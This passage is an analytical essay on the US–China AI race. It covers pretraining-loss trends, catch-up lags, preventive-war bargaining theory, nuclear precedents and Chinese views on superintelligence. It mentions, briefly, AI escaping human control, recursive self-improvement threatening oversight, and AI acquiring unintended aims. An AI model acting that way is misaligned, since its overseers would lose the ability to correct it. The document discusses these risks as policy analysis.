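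Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers frontier agents produced. Those agents date from mid-2026 at the latest, and the team plans to repeat the test as models improve. Much AI research has a measurable goal, such as making training cheaper, so agents could greatly speed up that research before they could write a good paper about it.

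### A sharp break in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures on how well its successive models predict the next piece of text. Language models learn to do this in pretraining, the first stage of building them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI developers to use such measurements to compare models and set shared safety standards, which could include limits on the speed of development.

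The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. If a model assigns probability *pᵢ* to the *i*th piece of a text of *N* pieces, its log-perplexity is −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*. A lower number means the model predicted the text better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of text from its own code that was not in the models' training data.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

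Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the data confirm pre-training still has room to improve. The data therefore count against a middle outcome that depends on AI progress levelling off. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

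Loss measures only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that AI is improving seven times as fast. GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more useful in that time.

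The break could also have come from OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to scale up pretraining, as gw (2026), another pseudonymous commenter, argues in *gw's Shortform*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the line is steep because OpenAI is working through a backlog with a stock of unused computing power, and the line should flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but agrees that the set of test text was small.

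Broader measures have not broken their trend in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026, in Swedish) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use the extra text they generate while working on a problem. A model might therefore be much better at prediction without gaining as much from thinking for longer.

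Loss also doesn't show which company is ahead, because companies split text into pieces differently and train on different data, so their numbers are not directly comparable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, and that curve also falls over time. Both curves could fall whether one company's lead was growing, shrinking, or nonexistent.

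### How quickly others catch up

In practice, followers have stayed close. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Anyone can download an open-weight model and, with enough chips, run it without its developer's permission. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reported a longer lag in cybersecurity, which matters more to an army than average benchmark performance does.

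Raschka's calculation compares publicly available models, but a decisive lead would probably first appear inside a company. OpenAI's loss data include an unreleased model that is clearly better than GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model it sells. Followers may be further behind the best internal models than the published lags suggest.

The gap in computing power looks much larger. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more electricity for the same work. The figure compares two sites rather than two countries, and developers can spread their work over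 many smaller data centres.

A follower with far less computing power can stay within a few months of the leader if an advance takes less computing to reproduce than to make. The leader has to run the experiments that fail, while the follower often needs to know only that something works. Even a published loss curve helps followers a little, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing one shows OpenAI's competitors more clearly where the company stands. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

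This advantage may shrink once AI does most of the research. Today a country with few chips can still have many excellent human researchers. If the researchers are AI systems, their number depends on the chips available to run them. A developer with 14 times the computing power, roughly the ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger, could run 14 times as many copies of an equally good model. The leader could also keep its best research systems off the market, so followers could not learn from them.

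A follower could still steal the leader's AI. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Stealing a model's weights would close the gap completely that day, but the gap might reopen. In the example where only the leader accelerates, suppose the follower steals everything at month 18 and continues at its old speed. By month 24 it is about 63 months of progress behind again. If the stolen AI also lets it work at the leader's speed at the time of the theft, it is only about 21 months behind. It can do that only if it has enough chips to run what it stole, so theft preserves a balance of power much better between countries with similar computing power.

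The evidence therefore doesn't support a confident prediction about whether leads will grow. It is consistent with AI having perhaps doubled the speed of research at one leading company while other developers remain months behind. That speedup is too small to produce a runaway lead, but large enough that the recent record of catching up doesn't reliably predict the next few years.

### From a growing lead to power over a nuclear rival

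Even a country with a runaway lead has to overcome a rival's nuclear weapons, and a small failure rate per warhead adds up to a large risk across an arsenal. If the rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one before launch, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If missile defences also stop 90% of the survivors, the chance that none gets through rises to about 82%, which still leaves an 18% chance of losing at least one city. To be 99% sure of losing none, the attacker would have to keep each warhead's chance of getting through below about 1 in 20,000.

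These numbers support Fearon, but they assume that each weapon fails independently of the others. If a flaw in the rival's command system disabled every weapon together, the number of warheads would be irrelevant. The countermeasures in Fearon's argument are largely ways to prevent this. Isolated computers do not share a network that an intruder could use, and a country with submarines, aircraft and mobile missiles does not depend on one kind of machine. Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would find a common weakness anyway, because nobody knows what such a system could discover. But its owner would have to trust a weakness that it could not fully test, and would be risking its own cities if the AI was wrong.

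The defender also has the easier task, because it needs only a few of its warheads to survive, while the attacker needs near-perfect success. The defender can therefore be well behind in AI and still keep its deterrent. The argument about slow diffusion is most useful here, since an attacker would have to manufacture interceptors and sensors in large numbers, install them and train people to operate them. A rival that saw this happening could build more missiles or hide the ones it had. AI-run factories could shorten the attacker's preparations, but they would also take time to build. A purely digital attack avoids most of these delays, so Fearon's conclusion depends heavily on the security of command systems.

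Nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade a country that has them, but few leaders would start a nuclear war because a rival had captured their export markets or won over their allies. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a country with far superior AI could dominate those without a nuclear protector. That country might end up setting most of the world's rules while remaining unable to conquer a handful of nuclear states. It would then be much more powerful than any other country but would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

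Deterrence also works best against attacks that the victim can recognise. Fearon worries about small groups using AI for mass subversion, and a government could use the same methods against a nuclear rival. It might bribe officials, manipulate public opinion or gradually take control of important companies, without any single act that would justify retaliation. It is very uncertain whether AI could weaken a well-guarded state this way, but if it could, the leader might win without destroying its rival's missiles.

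Fearon's argument also offers little reassurance about loss of control, which could happen even if every nuclear deterrent stayed secure. If he is right, racing is less likely to bring lasting dominance, the prize that makes it seem worthwhile. But this will weaken the incentive to race only if governments believe him. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect the technology to do, regardless of what it can actually do, and a state that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may act on that fear.

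## When a state that is losing the race would go to war

A government that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to attack early. It also has a reason to negotiate, because war is destructive and dangerous for both sides. Suppose two countries dispute a province and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. They could agree in advance on a division close to the one that fighting would likely produce, and share the fifth that war would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, therefore asks what stops rational governments from making such a deal.

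He finds two convincing answers. The first is private information. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has reason to exaggerate them. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a bargain to war but at least one would have an incentive to break the bargain later.

Preventive war belongs to the second kind. A rising state would gladly promise to limit its later demands in exchange for being left alone while it is weak. But once it is strong it can demand more, and no court or police force can make it keep that promise. Its declining rival foresees this and may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once the other side has grown stronger, whether or not it expects an invasion.

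Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austrian leaders thought that pressure might break up their empire. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon considers such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing".

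In this argument the two governments understand each other perfectly, and neither is especially greedy. Talks and hotlines between Washington and Beijing could therefore clear up every misunderstanding about AI without solving the commitment problem. Better information can even make war more likely. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) points out that Britain went to war in 1939 because, as it became more confident about what Hitler wanted, it concluded that it would rather fight him than satisfy him.

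### The condition for preventive war

Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the two sides' combined gain from not fighting. A simplified version of this condition uses only a few quantities.

Everything the two states dispute has a total value of 1. The declining state has a chance *p* of winning a war today and would suffer losses of *c* from fighting it. The winner takes everything permanently, so fighting now is worth *p* − *c* to the declining state on average.

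If the declining state waits, the present period accounts for 1 − *d* of the total value and the future for *d*. The most its rival can offer today is everything in dispute, which is worth 1 − *d*. Later, the declining state's chance of winning drops to *p*′. The rising state could then get 1 − *p*′ − *k* by fighting, where *k* is its own cost of war, and it will never settle for less than that. The most it can credibly leave to the other side is therefore *p*′ + *k*. The declining state prefers war if

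*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p*′ + *k*).

Suppose *p* is 0.5, *d* is 0.9 and both costs are 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.4, and waiting is worth at most 0.19 + 0.9*p*′, so war comes if *p*′ is below about 0.23. If *p*′ falls only to 0.3, waiting is worth up to 0.46 and peace holds, but if it falls to 0.1, waiting is worth at most 0.28 and the state goes to war. These numbers are invented to show how the condition works, and nobody has measured any of them for a conflict over AI.

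The condition assumes that the rising state will later concede as much as it credibly can, which makes peace easier to sustain. In Fearon's own model, the rising state instead later takes all it can, leaving its rival only what the rival could get by fighting, or nothing if fighting would be worse than surrender. The table compares the two assumptions, with *p* and *d* as before and the declining state's cost of war the same in both periods.

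| Costs of war | War if the rising state later concedes all it credibly can | War if the rising state later takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.1 | *p*′ below about 0.23 | *p*′ below about 0.43 |
| Both 0.35 | Never, even at *p*′ = 0 | *p*′ below about 0.41 |
| *c* = 0.35, *k* = 0 | *p*′ below about 0.06 | *p*′ below about 0.41 |
| *c* above 0.4 | Never | Never |

With both costs at 0.35, peace can survive even if the declining state loses all its military power, but only because the rising state would still suffer badly in a later war and so has reason to make concessions to avoid one. If superintelligence let the rising state win unharmed, *k* would fall to zero and the declining state would again have reason to attack first. The prospect of a perfect missile defence could therefore prompt an attack before anyone had built one. Whether AI could ever defeat a nuclear deterrent matters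 here mainly because it determines *k*.

The last row is the most reassuring. If *c* is above 0.4 for the declining state, no loss of power is large enough to justify an attack, however harshly its rival would treat it later. But *c* measures the harm from war as a share of what is at stake, so leaders who think their country's survival is at stake will put *c* lower for the same war. An all-out nuclear war would destroy most of what they wanted to save, so any reasonable estimate of *c* would be well above 0.4. The danger is greatest when leaders believe they can keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might believe this if it counted on its victim's fear of nuclear war to prevent full retaliation.

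The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. With both costs at 0.1, a fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1 in a single period leads to war. If the same fall takes four equal steps, the rising state can concede everything in dispute until the last step is complete. Waiting is then worth up to about 0.48 to the declining state, compared with 0.4 for fighting. A slower shift gives the rising state time to make enough concessions to prevent war. This is a separate argument for pacing AI development, and it would apply even if the technology were perfectly safe.

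### What the condition leaves out

This calculation assumes that the declining state knows exactly what is coming, but a real government would be much less certain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things that America's adversaries might doubt: that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to threaten their survival.

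Suppose the declining state thinks *p*′ will either fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.5. With both costs at 0.1 and a generous rival, it should attack only if it thinks the fall is more than about 67% likely. If it expects the rival to take everything it can, the threshold drops to about 17%. Uncertainty about the technology therefore restrains a state much less when it is sure that its rival would exploit any advantage.

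Uncertainty can also start wars that the condition would rule out. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger and both expect to win. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its forces. The model also leaves out accidents and automated systems that shorten the time for a decision, either of which could cause a war that neither government would have chosen.

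Other omissions have mixed effects. In the model, the declining state can only go to war or wait, although it could also try sabotage short of war. The model leaves out domestic politics and allies who might restrain either side. It also assumes that the value of winning the race is fixed. If the leader might lose control of its own superintelligence, waiting becomes worse for the declining state, but the leader has less to gain by continuing and more reason to accept a limit.

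Powell also describes how war can start without any shift in power. A state may fight because arming itself forever to deter an attack would cost more than trying to remove the threat. An AI competition that forced the weaker side to keep spending heavily on defence could eventually give it this reason to fight, even if the gap between the two countries stayed the same.

### Four decisions about nuclear programmes

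The closest precedents are decisions about whether to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons. A first bomb, like superintelligence, is expected to bring a sudden increase in power that other states can anticipate.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel's government feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make nuclear weapons. Iraq had no such weapons yet and was already at war with Iran, so it could do little in return. One raid was also enough to destroy the target. In the model's terms, the expected shift was large and *c* was small. But the raid only delayed Iraq, which continued in secret with a larger programme that inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991.

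American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964. President Kennedy was worried enough to have his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about it in Moscow, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

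The Soviet Union faced a harder version of the same question in 1969, when China had already tested a hydrogen bomb and had a few weapons that might have survived an attack. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear facilities. Historians disagree about whether Moscow was seriously planning an attack or trying to frighten Beijing into talks. The two governments began negotiations in the autumn, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

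The most important case is the Soviet bomb. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and several prominent Americans argued for using that advantage before it disappeared, but President Truman did not attack. In the early years the United States had few bombs, and a war would probably have meant fighting the Soviet army across Western Europe. American intelligence also thought the Soviets would most likely get the bomb in 1953, so their test in August 1949 came as a surprise. The following year NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, considered and rejected a preventive war.

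The attack on Osirak was the only one of these that went ahead, and the only one where the attacker could expect to suffer little as a result. This fits the condition well. The Soviet case also shows that a government openly hostile to a rival can hold a temporary monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon and still let the monopoly end.

But none of these governments expected to become defenceless, as a state facing a rival with superintelligence might. The Soviet bomb ended America's advantage without making the Soviet Union dominant, and China's first bomb left the United States far stronger than China. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that great powers will tolerate losing an advantage, but much weaker evidence about whether they would tolerate being overpowered.

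Four cases are also too few to give a rate. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* compared twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. It found that war usually followed if the declining state had a manoeuvre strategy, which aims to win quickly by disrupting the enemy's forces, and that the shift usually passed peacefully if the state had an attrition strategy, which aims to wear the enemy down. On this evidence, a state losing the AI race would be more likely to go to war if its leaders thought a few days of strikes would cripple the rival's AI programme than if they expected a long campaign.

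Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor's claim covers only wars that happened, so we can't tell from it how many shifts in power passed without one.

### Burdette and Demelash on AI

The most direct study of this danger is from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask how continued rapid progress towards AGI would affect international stability. They examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same main finding.

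Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*:

- What kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect.
- How well different preventive measures would work.
- How much those measures would cost.
- Whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, including coercive demands once it is stronger.

The first three correspond roughly to the quantities in the condition above. The fourth, how the rival would behave after winning, resembles the difference between the table's two columns. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. In their view, leaders might then gamble on an attack if they believed that their enemies were committed to destroying them and that the attack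 would not cause a general war. Leaders would have to hold all of these beliefs at once, which is a good reason to expect the probability to be low.

Clark concludes that warning governments about superintelligence may make both a treaty and a war more likely. A president who regards AI as an ordinary technology has no reason to bomb a data centre, but one who expects it to transform the world might. The same belief would also make a president accept an agreement that required a real sacrifice.

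Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The most likely attacker is then the country that is winning the race. This is consistent with the commitment problem, because the declining state is whichever one expects to be weaker later, and a country with a monopoly can only lose it. That country would also be in a better position to attack, since it would know from experience what AGI could do and might use its own AGI to fight more effectively. A laggard would have to attack a stronger rival over a technology that did not exist yet. However, the United States had a similar opportunity during its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s and did not use it, which is a reason not to take this argument too far.

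Some strategists in Washington are already considering the problem from the leader's side. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends a scenario exercise on how Washington might keep China from building AGI and at what point it would step in. It also expresses doubt that AGI would automatically bring dominance. Governments that shared that doubt would have much less reason to carry out any plans the exercise produced.

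*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is more pessimistic. It argues that both of Fearon's explanations for war, but especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. It disagrees with Burdette and Demelash partly about how likely governments are to hold the beliefs that would lead them to attack. Fearon's theory cannot settle that, since it only describes what governments would do if they held those beliefs.

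### Doubts, worries and Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues find good arguments on both sides of whether a losing state would go to war. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so policymakers have no experience of it and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to destroy the rival's programme. Because the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless.

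The first of these reasons could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues think war would become especially likely if a rival's best AI systems were clearly and rapidly improving themselves, because nobody could then call the danger theoretical. They also cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than leave Soviet missiles in Cuba, though those missiles would have left Moscow nowhere near a decisive strategic advantage. If a president would run that risk over a smaller shift in power, the destruction a nuclear war would cause does not rule out preventive action over AI. However, Kennedy began with a naval blockade instead of an air strike, and the crisis ended in a bargain.

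Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and this connects the AI race to a dispute that could cause a war anyway. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen the tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

Powell's article helps to explain why a compromise over Taiwan might be hard. He discusses bargaining over sources of military power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. A state that gives up part of such a territory is weaker in the next negotiation. This need not cause war if each concession shifts power only a little, because the stronger side can then take what it wants gradually. But bargaining can break down if a single concession, such as land that includes a mountain pass, shifts power sharply. Taiwan's chip factories may be like the pass, since control over them could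 change the balance in AI all at once.

A war might also ruin the factories, so conquest would be a poor way for Beijing to acquire them. But a losing state may care more about stopping its rival than about catching up. A blockade of Taiwan could cut off much of American AI companies' chip supply without an attack on American soil, so Beijing might see it as less risky than striking data centres in the United States. If the United States sent its navy to break the blockade, the two countries could end up in the war that Beijing had hoped to avoid. The war would probably appear to be about sovereignty, and outsiders might never learn how much AI had influenced its timing.

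### Making peace more attractive than war

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes three types of ways to prevent an attack on an AI programme. A state can protect its programme so that an attack would probably fail, which lowers *p*. It can threaten retaliation, which raises *c*, although this works poorly against covert attacks that it cannot trace. Or it can reassure and reward its rival, for example with greater openness or shared technology, which makes waiting more attractive.

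Only reassurance deals with the commitment problem itself. Fearon notes that a rising state can benefit from limiting its new strength, or transferring some of it, if this prevents an attack. European powers similarly used to expect a state that gained territory to let its rivals make compensating gains. The leader in AI could offer its rival access to its best models or a share of its computing power. Either would be harder to take back than a promise, but could also spread dangerous capabilities.

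Patell and Guest study whether the United States could instead convince other countries that it would not use superintelligence to threaten their survival. The two main difficulties they identify are that breaking a promise may do a country serious harm today but little once it has become overwhelmingly powerful, and that the people who made the promise may change their minds or leave office. A public pledge is weak for both reasons. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a pledge to a rival, especially if the country gained from it, and other governments might be unable to.

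Stronger measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to destroy its adversaries. Some of these would rely on technology that does not exist yet. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help countries make binding commitments, but a government would have to accept one before the AI gave it a decisive lead.

Patell and Guest think reassurance would be very difficult if everyone were certain that the United States alone would acquire such power, and considerably easier under realistic uncertainty. The earlier example shows why. With a generous rival, the declining state attacks only if it is more than about 67% sure that its power will collapse, so measures that lowered its estimate from 80% to 60% would be enough to keep the peace, even though it would still be afraid. The measures could also be temporary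 if the weaker state expected to catch up eventually or to gain some other advantage.

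## Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

Preventive war, sabotage and reckless launches all require governments that want superintelligence or fear a rival will get it first. A government is racing towards superintelligence only if that is its goal and its rival's progress makes it hurry. A country that builds AI quickly to improve its factories meets neither condition, even if it hopes to outsell every other country.

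In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. Many of the people who made this argument to him in defense of American strategy first admitted that they weren't experts on China. The argument depends on whether the two countries are racing to superintelligence, and it also assumes that Washington would slow down if Beijing did.

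### The American record

In 2024, a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. But the commission only advises Congress, and it asked for AGI, not superintelligence.

The Trump administration has used similar language. It called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote the plan's aims of "global AI dominance" and dismantling "unnecessary regulatory barriers". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. When Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump dismissed the idea. He said that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI, according to a New York Times report from that week cited by Rendall and colleagues.

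The administration's goal is less clear. "Dominance" could mean market share, military strength or control of the first superintelligence. The White House has also adopted "super intelligence", or "SI", as its name for AI in general, so the term in an American document may now refer only to today's models.

The administration's actions have been less consistent than its language. In early 2025 its cost-cutting team targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, a group that included most of the government's AI staff. That December Trump approved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but second-tier AI chip. "This decision is nuts," Jake Sullivan told The New York Times, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent*. The Brookings article defends the exports by arguing that AI progress had plateaued, a claim that is no longer tenable. But it is right that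 the dispute depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. A government that expected superintelligence to arrive within a few years and be decisive would have little reason to allow such chip sales to its rival.

In the week of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

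The case that the United States is racing is strongest for its companies, whose employees describe intense pressure not to slow down unless their competitors do too. The government has mostly encouraged the companies and removed obstacles for them. This is a weaker commitment than a national project, but it may produce superintelligence just as quickly.

### What Chinese officials want from AI

China's leaders seem to care more about using AI throughout the economy than about building superintelligence. The introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, contrasts a "messianic pursuit of superintelligence" in America with Beijing's pragmatic emphasis on specific uses. It adds that Xi Jinping has his own messianic belief that AI can fix all the country's problems. A government with that belief would invest heavily in AI whatever its rivals did, so heavy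 Chinese investment is weak evidence of a race.

Officials also worry that AI could threaten Communist Party rule. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, considers China's AI race inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay listing six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Thorbecke (2026), in the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, argues that Beijing worries more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue AI.

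The Chinese Communist Party's concern with control gives it good reason to be wary of a machine that nobody could control. But it also has reason to fear an American superintelligence, so the same concern could lead it either to race or to hold back.

For now, Beijing rejects calls to slow down and dismisses the loudest American warnings as fearmongering. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable, which would explain the refusal even if China had no plan for dominance. The calls also came mostly from American executives and researchers, while Trump himself opposed a slowdown. Beijing was therefore rejecting a slowdown that Washington had not offered to join, and it might respond differently to a mutual limit.

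China's conduct over chips is more informative than its speeches because it involves a sacrifice. Bessent described a "paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200 while they try to build their own chip industry. Two months earlier, Stan (2026) had also reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were not reaching China. A government that thought superintelligence was two years away and would decide everything would probably buy every good chip it could get. Passing them up suggests that Beijing expects a long competition in which dependence on American suppliers is the greater danger. This evidence is limited because Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, and the explanation for the low orders comes from an American official.

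Some Chinese scientists argue openly for caution. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpted a People's Daily commentator's interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said safety should be the top priority. Zeng warned that people might not understand much of what a superintelligence thought or did, which would make it harder to control. The newspaper noted that these views were not necessarily its own, but state media would be unlikely to publish them if the leadership had committed to building superintelligence as fast as possible.

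### Self-improving AI and the warning in Qiushi

Chinese companies are more ambitious than official policy suggests. NBC News reported in October 2025 that Alibaba had publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence. Alibaba's position challenged the common view that China cares only about practical applications, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that he also warned of new risks to human oversight.

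*Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by jacquesthibs (2026), gives more examples. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they may not see themselves as competing for world dominance. They could still help cause a loss of control, because a company can start a feedback loop of self-improvement without believing it could lead to superintelligence.

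In mid-November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" might give AI aims that people never intended and endanger humanity's existence, according to jacquesthibs. The China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest statement about existential risk from such an authoritative publication. The Chinese term is a little ambiguous, and some readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

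The warning doesn't call for slower development, and some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, it weakens the claim that the Party's leading thinkers are unaware of the danger or regard it as an American fantasy. It is less clear what they will do about it, since taking superintelligence seriously gives a government more reason both to accept limits and to fear coming second.

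### Whether the race is an American story

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and that American racing could change this. They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also see no sign in China's public statements or behavior that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

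They rely partly on *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter by the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He examined the story that China is racing America to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance, and concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Rendall and colleagues think some people who warn of a race with China believe what they say, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition overstated a foreign danger. An AI company that says China is about to win can use the claim to argue against regulation, and few politicians know enough to challenge it.

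Their warning about provocation rests on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe. If the United States races because it wrongly thinks China is racing, China sees an opponent trying to gain overwhelming power and may start racing too. American officials would then take this as proof that China had been racing from the start.

Beijing may see American policy this way. According to Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Fudan professor Cai Cuihong says the last three American administrations all assumed that China is their most important competitor in AI. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing. They also thought further curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

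As part of their remedy, Rendall and colleagues propose safety research that the United States could do on its own and share. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They cite a precedent from the Cold War, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would also signal that the United States did not want a race. But any safety method that made powerful AI more reliable could also make it more useful, so the United States would have to choose carefully what to share.

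The argument has two weaknesses. First, American companies may have promoted the idea of a Chinese sprint for selfish reasons, but the idea could still have been true, or have become true since. Second, most of the evidence about Chinese behaviour that Rendall and colleagues cite dates from 2025 and the first half of 2026, before Zhipu and Tencent's recent remarks on self-improving AI. Public evidence would also look much the same if Beijing had a secret programme, although it would be hard to hide the data centres and chip purchases that a serious one would need.

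Ó hÉigeartaigh denies only that China is in a race for superintelligence and permanent dominance. He could be right even if China and the United States are competing fiercely over chips, exports and military AI.

### How quickly intentions can change

A cautious American strategist could accept everything Rendall and colleagues say about China today and still want to race. A government can change its mind in a week, but chip factories and large data centres take years to build. If the United States slowed down because China seemed uninterested in superintelligence, and China then became interested, the United States might have given up a lead it could not easily recover. For this reason, military planners often prepare for what a rival could do.

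Opinion about AI in China has moved quickly. For a long time, several AI experts insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is coming and will transform the world. The warning in *Qiushi* came just over a year after NBC's report on Alibaba. Popa (2026) reports in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that in July 2026 Beijing was considering whether to restrict foreign access to the country's best open models. A country pursuing a decisive advantage would be unlikely to give away its best models, so a decision to restrict access would be much better evidence that China is racing than another speech about AI leadership.

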